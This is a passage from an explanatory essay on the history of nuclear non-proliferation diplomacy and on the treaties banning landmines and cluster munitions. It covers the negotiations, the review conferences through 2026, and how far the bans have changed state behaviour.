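A government can negotiate for decades without agreeing to anything and still claim that it has complied with Article VI. The article calls for negotiations on ending the arms race "at an early date" but sets no date for disarmament. Mexico's draft put the duty to negotiate on the nuclear powers alone, but the final text puts it on every party. The treaty names no body to decide whether a party is negotiating in good faith. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan as finding it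 "amazing that anyone ever took it seriously".

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the treaty's disarmament clause obliges states to conclude nuclear disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them, but its advisory opinions are not binding.

### The missing security guarantees

States that gave up nuclear weapons wanted protection from those that kept them. In a 1966 memorandum, the eight non-aligned members suggested that the treaty, or declarations made alongside it, could ban the use of nuclear weapons and assure the security of states without them. Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), the most detailed history of the negotiations, traces what happened to this suggestion.

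In February 1966 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a clause banning the use of nuclear weapons against parties that had none on their territory. The clause would not have protected West Germany, where the United States kept nuclear weapons. Washington opposed almost every proposal to prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. Egypt and Romania drafted their own clauses after August 1967, and Nigeria proposed an article promising help to a state under nuclear attack or threat. The nuclear powers replied that the subject was too complicated for the treaty.

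They offered a Security Council resolution instead. Resolution 255, adopted on 19 June 1968, recognised that a nuclear attack on a state without nuclear weapons would require the Council to act immediately. Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution was weak because the states most able to make such an attack included permanent members of the Council, which could veto any response. When Fisher was asked at a congressional hearing whether the United States would have to protect Egypt from an Israeli nuclear attack, he answered that the resolution added nothing to existing duties under the UN Charter.

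### Tlatelolco and joining in stages

Latin American states got a better guarantee through the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which they signed in February 1967. In its second protocol, outside nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties. Shaker notes that the United States usually opposed such promises but made an exception for this protocol. The Soviet Union did not sign it until 1978.

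Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who led the negotiations, had to deal with governments that disagreed about when the treaty should start. Brazil wanted nobody to be bound until everybody was. Mexico wanted willing states to begin at once. The compromise set four conditions for entry into force:

1. Every state in the region ratifies.
2. Outside countries with territories in the region accept the treaty's rules there.
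3. Every nuclear power signs up to the guarantee.
4. The parties agree to international inspections.

Each government could then waive any or all of these conditions. The treaty took effect immediately among states that had waived them all. Mexico did so, and by April 1969 eleven states were bound, enough to set up an agency to run the treaty. Brazil and Chile ratified without waiving the conditions, and Argentina signed but delayed ratification. All three were fully bound by 1994, and Cuba followed in 2002.

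García Robles's waiver kept reluctant governments inside the treaty without letting them delay it. The 1996 test ban has no such waiver. But joining in stages does not suit every problem equally well. Mexico faced no nuclear rival and risked little by going first, whereas a government with a hostile neighbour may reasonably want the neighbour to join at the same time.

### The vote of June 1968

The negotiations moved to the General Assembly in the spring of 1968. Mexico's president told the country's delegation to seek changes that would widen support, act as a bridge between Latin American governments and protect the Treaty of Tlatelolco, according to the *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1968). The superpowers accepted some Latin American changes and added words on nuclear disarmament to the preamble at Yugoslavia's suggestion. But Argentina and Brazil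 would not support a treaty that banned peaceful nuclear explosions, according to the *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968).

On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's official record, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. Of the eight non-aligned states in the Geneva committee, Ethiopia, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and Egypt voted in favour, and Brazil, Burma and India abstained.

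India and Brazil had already told the other non-aligned members that Mexico's proposals did not go far enough, but their deeper objections were not about wording. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons because of Pakistan and China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. The treaty defined a nuclear power as a state that had exploded a device before 1967, so India could join only by giving up that option. A stronger Article VI was unlikely to change India's position.

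Brazil's military government regarded the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty. It wanted to develop its own nuclear explosives for engineering, but the treaty treated all such devices as potential weapons. Article V offered Brazil only the benefits of other countries' explosions. American officials feared that the refusals would spread, since Pakistan would not join without India, and Argentina and Chile would not join without Brazil. Brazil joined in 1998, but India still has not.

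### Did the non-aligned make the bargain?

Many diplomats describe the NPT as a bargain in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for disarmament and help with nuclear energy. On this view, the non-aligned states helped write the treaty. Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat, organized his history around the five principles of 1965, as though the treaty had grown out of them. Lottaz and Iwama, in a book on Europe's neutral and non-aligned states, trace the influence of countries including Ireland and Sweden. The Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* calls Mexican diplomats "crucial" in building agreement among the eighteen delegations.

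There is a good case that the superpowers dictated the treaty. Washington and Moscow privately agreed on the central prohibitions before the other delegations saw the draft. William Foster, who headed the US disarmament agency, described Mexico's amendments as "the fall-back for which we have been preparing", so the Americans had expected to make concessions to win support. The hardest negotiations, over inspections, involved Washington, Moscow and the Western European states that already had their own inspection system. President Johnson joked that the Germans "had practically written the Treaty".

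Both accounts are partly right. The superpowers decided what the treaty would forbid, and the non-aligned states had a large say in what the superpowers offered in return. Without Mexico and Sweden there would probably still have been a treaty in 1968 with the same prohibitions, but disarmament would have stayed in the preamble. It is less clear that the amendments won many signatures. Burr points out that the evidence comes mainly from American files, and that other countries' archives might show whether the changes mattered to the governments they were meant to persuade. India and Brazil refused to sign, which suggests that the changes did not matter to some governments.

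### South Africa and the 1995 extension

Article X required the parties to decide, twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. West Germany and Italy, both American allies, had objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, so the non-aligned states could not take the credit for this clause. A German diplomat told American officials in October 1967 that his government had hoped the non-aligned states would take up the issue.

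The treaty took effect in March 1970, so the decision on how long to extend it fell due in 1995. The United States, Britain, France and Russia wanted a permanent extension. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred renewable fixed periods, which would have let them demand progress on disarmament at each renewal. The Non-Aligned Movement discussed the question in Bandung during the extension conference but could not agree on a position.

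South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons, joined the NPT in 1991 and entered the Movement only the year before the conference. It broke with those who wanted a limited extension. Its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, backed a permanent extension but proposed pairing it with a stronger review process and a set of principles by which the parties could judge each other's conduct. Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, the conference president, built a package around these proposals.

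The conference produced three decisions, on the review process, the principles and permanent extension, and a resolution on the Middle East sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia (texts in Simpson and Elbahtimy, *NPT Briefing Book*, 2018). Arab states had wanted the resolution because Israel remained outside the treaty. UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2023) gives an insider's account of how Dhanapala brought the conference to a decision without a vote.

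The principles included a test ban by 1996, immediate talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. They were political promises, whereas the extension was legally binding.

A Canadian resolution to extend the treaty permanently had more than a hundred sponsors and needed only about ninety votes, so South Africa did not save the treaty. It did make it possible to avoid a vote that would have left a resentful minority, and it won promises that the winning side did not strictly need to make. Its critics could fairly reply that the non-aligned states gave up their best source of leverage in exchange for those promises. The nuclear powers kept one of them on time, when they signed the test ban in September 1996.

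### The New Agenda Coalition and the thirteen steps

In June 1998, weeks after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia, South Africa and Sweden called for a new disarmament agenda. Slovenia soon left, and the other seven became known as the New Agenda Coalition. The coalition included members of the Non-Aligned Movement, neutral European states and New Zealand, a Western country that had banned nuclear-armed ships from its ports, so opponents could not easily dismiss it as one bloc's project.

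At the 2000 review conference, the coalition negotiated directly with the five recognised nuclear powers, and the conference then agreed by consensus on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. The most important was an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. In 1967 Fisher had refused to let nuclear abolition come before general disarmament. The 2000 document put the two in separate steps, which made it harder for the nuclear powers to use general disarmament as a reason to postpone nuclear abolition.

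Most of the specific steps failed within a few years. The document called for preserving the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. Russia then abandoned START II, an arms reduction treaty that the parties had promised to bring into force. Talks on weapons material were supposed to finish within five years but never properly began, partly because of the rivalry between India and Pakistan. George W. Bush's administration took a narrow view of Article VI, and the 2005 review conference ended without agreement on a substantive document.

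Burr puts the reduction in American and Russian arsenals at 85 per cent from Cold War levels. But the two governments made these cuts mostly through their own decisions and bilateral treaties, and it would be hard to show that the thirteen steps caused any of them.

The 2010 conference agreed a new action plan and called for a meeting in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That meeting did not happen. By 2017 many non-nuclear states had given up waiting and negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons, without the states that had them.

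### The 2026 review conference

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 but failed to agree on a final document, the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports. It was the third NPT review conference in a row to fail. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

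This time the main obstacle was paragraph 15 of the draft, which permanently ruled out nuclear weapons for Iran. The American delegation insisted on language criticising Iran, according to anonymous diplomats. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear facilities.

The conference president was Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, which belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement. After seeing that there was no consensus, he decided not to put the document forward, saying that he wanted to stay neutral. This meant that no government had to formally block the text. The Movement was poorly placed to mediate because Iran is a member. On the first day, the United States had objected at length to the Movement's nomination of Iran as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents.

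Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. Following this advice would have removed the worst obstacle, but Viet said other sections caused difficulties too. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* that the parties were still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process "is becoming irrelevant".

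The treaty has been permanent since 1995, so a failed review conference does not legally weaken it, and non-aligned states can no longer bargain over its extension. Any party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but a government that only wants faster disarmament would gain little by leaving.

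## How did middle powers get landmines and cluster munitions banned?

The states that banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 decided they could go ahead without the United States, Russia and China. In each case, talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had failed to produce a ban. The states that wanted one then held their own conferences, where they set the terms for taking part and wrote the treaty. The non-aligned states of the 1960s had to bargain with the superpowers, because a nuclear treaty without the superpowers would have achieved very little.

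### The landmine rules of 1996

Anti-personnel mines explode when somebody steps on them or comes close, and they stay dangerous for decades after a war. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, aid and human rights groups found that mines were disrupting their work across the developing world. A handful of these groups launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, and by 1997 it had more than a thousand member organisations.

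The CCW already limited the use of mines. At a review conference that closed on 3 May 1996, its parties extended the limits to civil wars and agreed to phase out mines that could not destroy or deactivate themselves, but left other mines almost untouched. They also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode near a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) feared that governments would claim some other main purpose for a mine. The fear was reasonable, since a campaigner quoted in Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* said Britain had reclassified one of its models as a "runway denial mine".

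Maslen and Herby, who attended the treaty negotiations for the ICRC, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that more than 40 states already favoured a total ban. Wurst counts only four states that backed wording for a total ban during the review conference. Most of the others probably saw no point in pressing for something the mine producers would block.

### Canada's invitation and Austria's draft

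In the spring of 1996 the campaign asked governments that wanted a ban to identify themselves, and then met them in Geneva. Canada offered to host a larger meeting to work out a strategy. Fifty states took part in Ottawa that October, including the United States, Britain and France, and another 24 sent observers. At the closing session, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, which had not yet been written.

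Williams, who coordinated the campaign, writes in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that even the committed governments "were horrified". But they had just declared themselves in favour of a ban, so refusing was awkward. According to the lawyer Casey-Maslen, Axworthy and his staff had concluded that the consensus tradition in UN disarmament forums would defeat any attempt at a ban there.

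Austria circulated a draft within weeks. It consulted other governments at a series of conferences but revised the text itself. Its second draft, in March 1997, removed the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The first draft had given states five years to clear their mines, which heavily mined countries could not have managed. The final treaty allows ten years, with extensions of up to ten years each.

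Supporters of a ban argued hardest over inspections. Germany wanted checks like those in other disarmament treaties, while Mexico thought them impractical and wrong in principle for a humanitarian treaty. After a conference in Bonn in April, the words "verification" and "on-site challenge inspection" disappeared from the draft. A Western negotiator told Wurst that a few hundred illegal mines would matter far less than one illegal nuclear test, so the treaty did not need to catch every violation quickly. The final text lets a majority of the parties send a fact-finding mission to a state suspected of a violation.

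In June, 97 states signed a declaration in Brussels that sent the third Austrian draft to a final conference in Oslo. The Norwegian hosts gave a vote only to states that had endorsed the declaration, and everyone else could attend as an observer. If consensus proved impossible, a two-thirds majority would decide.

### Oslo, September 1997

Ninety states took part in the Oslo conference and 32 observed. They elected Jacob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador in Geneva, as president. The United States had announced only in August that it would participate fully, and it arrived with a list of demands:

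- permission to keep using anti-personnel mines in Korea;
- an exemption for anti-tank weapons that scatter anti-personnel mines around the anti-tank ones;
- a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked;
- later, in place of the Korean exemption, a nine-year delay before certain duties took effect.

The American delegation proposed a small change to the draft's definitions concerning anti-tank weapons. The draft allowed devices that stop people from tampering with an anti-tank mine, provided the devices were attached to the mine or placed under it, and the United States wanted to add "or near". *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reports that one negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

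Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some American demands, but most states with mines in the ground wanted no exceptions. African delegations made up about a third of the participants, and an amendment needed 60 of the 90 votes, so they could defeat one with the help of a few others. In the corridors, delegates also argued that concessions to Washington were pointless because Russia and China would stay out anyway.

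On 16 September the conference suspended its work for 24 hours at the United States' request. The Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, called President Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except the delay, and the campaign denounced the idea. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said he needed an adequate transition period because he would not leave American soldiers less secure. On 17 September the United States withdrew and the conference agreed on the text. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, Axworthy said that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

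Selebi never called a vote. He and the delegates who chaired the smaller groups judged where the majority stood and moved on, which let the conference finish ahead of schedule. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, 39 of them African, according to Africa Confidential's *Africa's role*. The treaty entered into force in March 1999, after 40 ratifications.

### Norway repeats the method

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these submunitions fail to explode and later kill civilians, much as mines do. Israel's use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 left perhaps a million unexploded submunitions.

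That November about 30 countries urged the CCW's review conference to act. The conference agreed only to another meeting of experts, and on its last day Norway announced that it would hold its own conference. Norway led the process with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. The table draws on the United Nations' procedural history, *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012), and on *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008), an account by a researcher who followed the talks.

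| Conference | States present | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo, February 2007 | 49 | 46 promise a treaty by the end of 2008 |
| Lima, May 2007 | 67 | States discuss a first draft |
| Vienna, December 2007 | 138 | Only one gap remains for exempting explosive weapons |
| Wellington, February 2008 | 124 | The draft goes forward unchanged |
| Dublin, May 2008 | 107 | All 107 adopt the treaty |

The United States stayed away this time, but many of its allies came, and some of them wanted to keep their weapons. At the Wellington meeting, Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan and Britain tried to write their own proposals into the draft. Canada, which had led the campaign against landmines, was among those asking for exceptions. Don MacKay of New Zealand, who chaired the meeting, refused to negotiate the text before Dublin. He collected the proposals in a separate document, and the allies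 then demanded equal status for it. The final declaration, reproduced in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, called the draft "the basic proposal" and forwarded the rest as "other relevant proposals". The distinction would have mattered in a vote at Dublin, which the allies feared.

Costa Rica, Indonesia, Lebanon and other mainly developing countries also made agreement difficult, because they wanted no exemptions at all. In Dublin, MacKay asked the governments that wanted to keep a weapon to defend it in open meetings, where campaigners, UN officials and the ICRC could question them. He often asked Colin King, a former British soldier and bomb-disposal expert, for a technical opinion. Most proposed exemptions failed. The one that survived covers weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms, seek out a single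 target, and be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which holds two submunitions, qualified, but most experts thought no American cluster weapon did.

Britain fought hard to keep a rocket fired from its Apache helicopters. On the opening day of the conference, several retired generals published a letter in *The Times* urging the government to give up all its cluster munitions. Nine days later, Prime Minister Gordon Brown did so.

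### The clause on joint operations

The other dispute in Dublin was over joint operations with the United States. Allied governments worried that their soldiers could be prosecuted if American forces used cluster munitions in one. Britain had a further problem because it was legally responsible for American bases on its territory, which probably stored these weapons. Stephen Mull, an American official, told reporters that the draft could even stop American warships from delivering disaster relief to countries that joined the treaty. Officials from other NATO countries found this puzzling.

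Swiss ambassador Christine Schraner Burgener handled the subject in meetings of fewer than 20 delegations. Britain wanted an explicit right to "host" states that possessed cluster munitions, but many governments outside those meetings saw this as a loophole. The conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, removed the reference to hosting, and Britain accepted the rest.

The result was Article 21, which allows parties to take part in military operations with states that use cluster munitions. But a party may not "expressly request the use of cluster munitions" when it alone controls the choice of weapon. The clause made it much easier for American allies to support the treaty, according to Arms Control Today's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty*. Campaigners sharply criticised it but failed to get it changed.

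The cluster-munitions treaty does not make clear whether non-parties may store the weapons at bases on a party's territory. Four days after the Dublin conference ended, one British minister said that the United States would eventually have to remove its cluster munitions from British territory, and two days later another said that the treaty did not require this. The non-aligned memorandum of 1962 on nuclear tests was vague on the main point in dispute, and the quarrel continued. The Dublin treaty was ambiguous only about what non-parties could store on a party's soil, and it clearly banned a party's own cluster munitions.

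O'Ceallaigh issued a complete text on 28 May and refused to reopen it, except for Lebanon, which wanted stronger wording on help from countries that had used cluster munitions. After checking with London, he added the word "strongly" and called it a correction. Zambia, speaking for the African states, had already warned that they would reconsider their support if anyone else reopened the package. The conference adopted the treaty by acclamation on 30 May, and 94 states signed it in Oslo that December. India signed neither this treaty nor the landmine treaty, and Brazil signed only the landmine treaty.

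### Why the free-standing processes worked

The main advantage of leaving the CCW was that opponents could no longer block a ban by withholding consensus. At Oslo in 1997, the Austrian draft, which was a total ban, would stand unless a two-thirds majority agreed to change it, so the United States had to find that majority. The rule had this effect even though nobody voted, because delegations could tell whether a proposed change had enough support to pass.

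The bans depended on having a finished draft. In January 2008 the CCW's experts produced a one-page definition of a cluster munition with 40 square brackets and more than 50 possible readings, according to Borrie. The Austrian- and Norwegian-led groups listened to everyone but chose the wording themselves. This gave the drafters a lot of power, and several American allies complained that the process lacked transparency.

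Restricting entry was probably less important than it looks. The Brussels and Wellington declarations kept out governments that rejected a ban altogether, but those that wanted a weaker ban could sign and take part. At first, 82 states endorsed the Wellington declaration, and 119 had endorsed it by the first week of the Dublin conference. American allies pressed for exceptions in both negotiations, but the draft and the voting rule limited what they could get.

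The deadlines mattered because they kept reluctant governments from supporting a ban in general while postponing it. The alternative in 1997, which Washington preferred, was to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where India had blocked the nuclear test ban the year before. That summer the conference got only as far as appointing an Australian diplomat to consult about a possible mandate, and the Syrian delegate had to leave the room for the appointment to go through.

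Campaigners did much of the preparatory work, and their influence was greatest where they had access. The landmine campaign wrote its own draft treaty, and Austria adopted parts of it. Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each included a campaigner in their national delegation in Oslo. Unlike the campaign, the ICRC could not criticise individual governments publicly, but it had better contacts with armed forces. In Dublin, the open talks on definitions, where observers were active, left a narrow exemption, while the closed talks on joint operations produced a broad one. Secrecy may not explain the difference, since the allies also cared more about joint operations than about keeping particular weapons.

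Evidence from the field was most useful against technical arguments. Some governments wanted to exempt self-destructing submunitions, such as the M85, because these were supposed to leave few duds. For the Vienna conference, King, a Norwegian defence research institute and the charity Norwegian People's Aid compared official test data with what they had found in Lebanon. They showed that the self-destruct mechanism did not make the M85 safe enough, and defence ministries could no longer rely on test results that nobody else had checked.

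The same approach would not necessarily work for another weapon. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) lists high policy uncertainty, the chance to reframe an issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships as ingredients of a successful campaign. The landmine campaign had all of them. It presented mines as a medical and humanitarian problem at a time when the end of the Cold War had weakened the superpowers' control over diplomacy. Media attention after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, just before the Oslo conference also helped. According to Kenneth Rutherford's *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*, governments changed their minds about landmines in under fifteen months, a speed that is hard to explain by procedure alone.

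The Broker's *Bottom up arms control* argues that the states behind the cluster-munition ban gave up some legitimacy by leaving the broadest possible forum. That forum's inability to reach a decision weakens the objection. Still, a Danish ambassador who attended both sets of talks pointed out in 2008 that the countries holding more than 90 per cent of the world's cluster munitions had stayed out of Norway's process.

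### The rival protocol of 2011

The CCW eventually offered an alternative. In November 2007, with the Norwegian process under way, its parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. Borrie doubts they would have done even this without the competition. Four years later they had a draft protocol, which gives a good idea of what the major military powers would have accepted if nobody had taken negotiations outside the CCW.

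The draft banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones, though governments could delay some of the restrictions for 12 years. The United States strongly backed it, and China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave it at least tacit support, according to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*. American officials said the 1980 rule alone would prohibit more than two million weapons in their stockpile.

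Some parties to the 2008 treaty also defended the draft. France told the review conference that the protocol would affect four to five times as many weapons as the treaty alone, and that regulating a weapon did not make it legitimate. Australia thought the two agreements could coexist. Ireland would have welcomed binding rules for states outside the treaty, but only if they were compatible with it, according to a record from the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2012).

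Opponents thought the draft gave up too much, because the oldest weapons were the ones armies were least likely to use and the newer ones were killing civilians. Austria's Alexander Kmentt said the text asked parties to the 2008 treaty for a "seal of approval for continued use". The United States tried to meet this objection on the last afternoon, 25 November, by deleting the references to use.

The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) describes what followed. After a 50-minute break, Costa Rica spoke for 50 states, including Austria, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, and said that the text did not command a consensus. The president asked whether any party opposed adoption. The question surprised the Honduran delegate, since Costa Rica had just spoken on his country's behalf. The president then dropped the protocol. Poland complained, correctly, that 50 states were not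 a majority, but the CCW's rules did not require a majority to block a text.

The consensus rule that had driven Norway out in 2006 thus let supporters of a ban block a weaker agreement. They could have stood aside, since a protocol binds only the states that ratify it. Supporters of the landmine ban had tolerated the CCW's 1996 protocol, and Maslen and Herby valued it as a minimum standard for countries outside the Ottawa treaty. But that protocol came before the landmine ban, while the 2011 draft would have permitted weapons that more than a hundred states had already agreed to prohibit.

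The refusal probably mattered less than the stockpile figures suggest. The United States was the draft protocol's strongest backer, but its policy already met or exceeded the requirements, so the protocol would have changed little there. It could have mattered more for Russia, which estimated that compliance would cost producers billions of dollars. After the draft failed without a vote, the American delegation said that it would continue its voluntary policy, and the CCW has never adopted a protocol on cluster munitions.

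## What does a treaty achieve when the main military powers stay out?

The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined the landmine treaty or the cluster-munition treaty. Both treaties have changed what their members own and use, but it is harder to show that they have changed how other countries behave. Several members left in 2025 and 2026.

### What the members gave up

The campaign groups that pressed for the two bans publish a yearly report on each, *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor*. These groups want the treaties to succeed, but their counts are the most thorough available. The table draws on accounts of the 2026 editions in MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Mines Action Canada (2026) and MAG (2026). The number of mines destroyed comes from Human Rights Watch (2024).

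| | Landmine treaty (1997) | Cluster-munition treaty (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112 |
| Weapons the members have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million submunitions |
| Recorded casualties worldwide, 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |
| Change from 2024 | Up 10 per cent | Up nearly 240 per cent |
| Governments that recently used the weapon | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |

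The landmine casualties include people hurt by other unexploded ordnance. Ukraine was the only government in the last row using a weapon it had promised to give up.

Forty-two members of the cluster-munition treaty declared stockpiles and had destroyed all of them by the end of 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Six members keep some live munitions for research and training. The treaty has no inspectors, so outsiders rely heavily on members' yearly reports. Only about half of members file these reports regularly, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

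Many treaty members had little use for landmines or cluster munitions, so giving them up may have been easy. Colombia is a better test of whether the landmine treaty restrains its members. It joined in 2000, destroyed its stockpile and cleared the minefields around its own bases while fighting guerrillas who kept laying mines. Armed groups there still lay them. Nobody has confirmed any use of cluster munitions by a member of the treaty banning them. The one open case is in Mali, a member state, where somebody used them in the north in May 2026, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that it was not possible to confirm who.

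Landmine casualties have tracked wars more closely than treaty membership. The Monitor's lowest recorded annual landmine total was about 3,500, in 2013. Common Dreams reported that mines and other explosive remnants killed 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024. In 2025 they killed at least 1,955 and injured 4,930, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). That was the highest annual total since 2020.

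Just over half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), which have never joined the landmine treaty. Syria's number rose by more than half because many civilians returning home after the fall of the Assad government walked into old minefields. Attacks, rather than leftover duds, caused 946 of the 1,063 cluster-munition casualties, and all of those attacks took place in Ukraine and Myanmar. Both totals show how little the treaties protect people in wars between or within states that never joined, but they are a poor measure of whether members keep their promises.

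### How stigma is supposed to work

Supporters of the bans say the treaties also restrain countries that have not joined. At a treaty meeting in June 2026 a Norwegian campaigner described a norm and stigma "reaching far beyond States Parties alone", according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). Supporters argue that once most governments have outlawed a weapon, using it becomes embarrassing even for a government that never signed. Allies that did sign complain, and their soldiers cannot ask for the weapon in joint operations. They add that banks and pension funds stop financing the companies that make the weapon, some companies stop making it, and it becomes harder to buy.

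Trade and production fit this account fairly well. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by 2024 the Monitor listed about a dozen. Legal transfers of mines between governments had almost stopped. Belgium banned investment in cluster-munition makers in 2007, and about ten other countries later did the same. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known maker had stopped production.

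In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. Financial pressure can apparently close a production line that has few customers, but a government that wants the weapon can pay for a new one. Eighteen countries, including India and Brazil, still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Handicap International lists evidence of new production in nine, including India, China and Russia.

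Campaigners also argue that the stigma against cluster munitions has influenced states outside the treaty. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports that two of these states, Israel and Cambodia, protested when an enemy allegedly used the weapon on them. The protests are weak evidence of stigma, because a government under bombardment would object to most weapons used against it, and Israel signed its contract to produce cluster munitions in the same month that the Monitor published the claim.

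United Nations votes are slightly better evidence. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 that were not members of the cluster-munition treaty, backed the yearly General Assembly resolution supporting it. But the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, joined only by Russia.

### American landmine policy since 1997

The United States refused to sign the landmine treaty and has mostly behaved as though it had. It stopped making anti-personnel mines in 1997, and since the Gulf War of 1991 its forces are known to have used only one such munition, in Afghanistan in 2002. Congress had halted exports in 1992. The export ban and the end of large-scale use came before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused them. Official policy has changed with almost every president:

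- In 1998 Bill Clinton set a goal of joining by 2006, if the armed forces could find alternatives.
- In 2004 George W. Bush dropped that goal, but promised to stop using mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves after 2010.
- In 2014 Barack Obama ruled out using anti-personnel mines anywhere except Korea.
- In 2020 Donald Trump lifted that limit, and in 2022 Joe Biden restored it.
- In December 2025 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to drop Biden's policy.

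If the stigma influenced Washington as campaigners describe, its effect should have been strongest under Obama and Biden, who both said they wanted to move towards the treaty. Yet both kept an exception for Korea, where American planners had the clearest use for mines. In November 2024 Biden made another exception by approving a transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had promised under the treaty never to acquire them. Campaigners demonstrated against the decision at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia that month (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

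American restraint lasted about three decades, but the United States fought no war in that time where it badly needed mines, so the restraint could equally reflect a norm or indifference. The decision to send mines to Ukraine is a better test of the norm because the military case was strong, and the stigma did not prevent the transfer.

### Cluster munitions for Ukraine

The Biden administration had faced the same choice over cluster munitions in 2023. Ukraine was running short of artillery shells, and the United States had large stocks of older shells filled with submunitions. In July Biden agreed to send them, and further shipments followed into 2024. American law barred exports of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1 per cent. The Pentagon put the rate for these shells at no more than 2.35 per cent, so Biden used a waiver.

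The stigma against cluster munitions had some effect, but it did not stop the United States from sending them to Ukraine. Biden called the decision very difficult, and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the administration had put it off for as long as it could because of the danger to civilians. Ukraine promised in writing not to use the shells in towns and to record where it fired them. Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Spain, all members of the treaty, publicly opposed the weapon.

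German journalists reported in 2024 that some of the shells had come from an American depot at Miesau in Germany, which is a member of the treaty. Germany did not use the treaty's ambiguity about allied stockpiles to object. A similar question arose in August 2026, when the US State Department told Congress about a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine. Handicap International notes that the private companies involved include some from Bulgaria, also a member.

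An ally's disapproval, then, seems to mean a delay and some conditions for Washington. The effect might be greater if the allies refused to let the weapons through, but during a war in Europe they had their own reasons for wanting Ukraine to have shells.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

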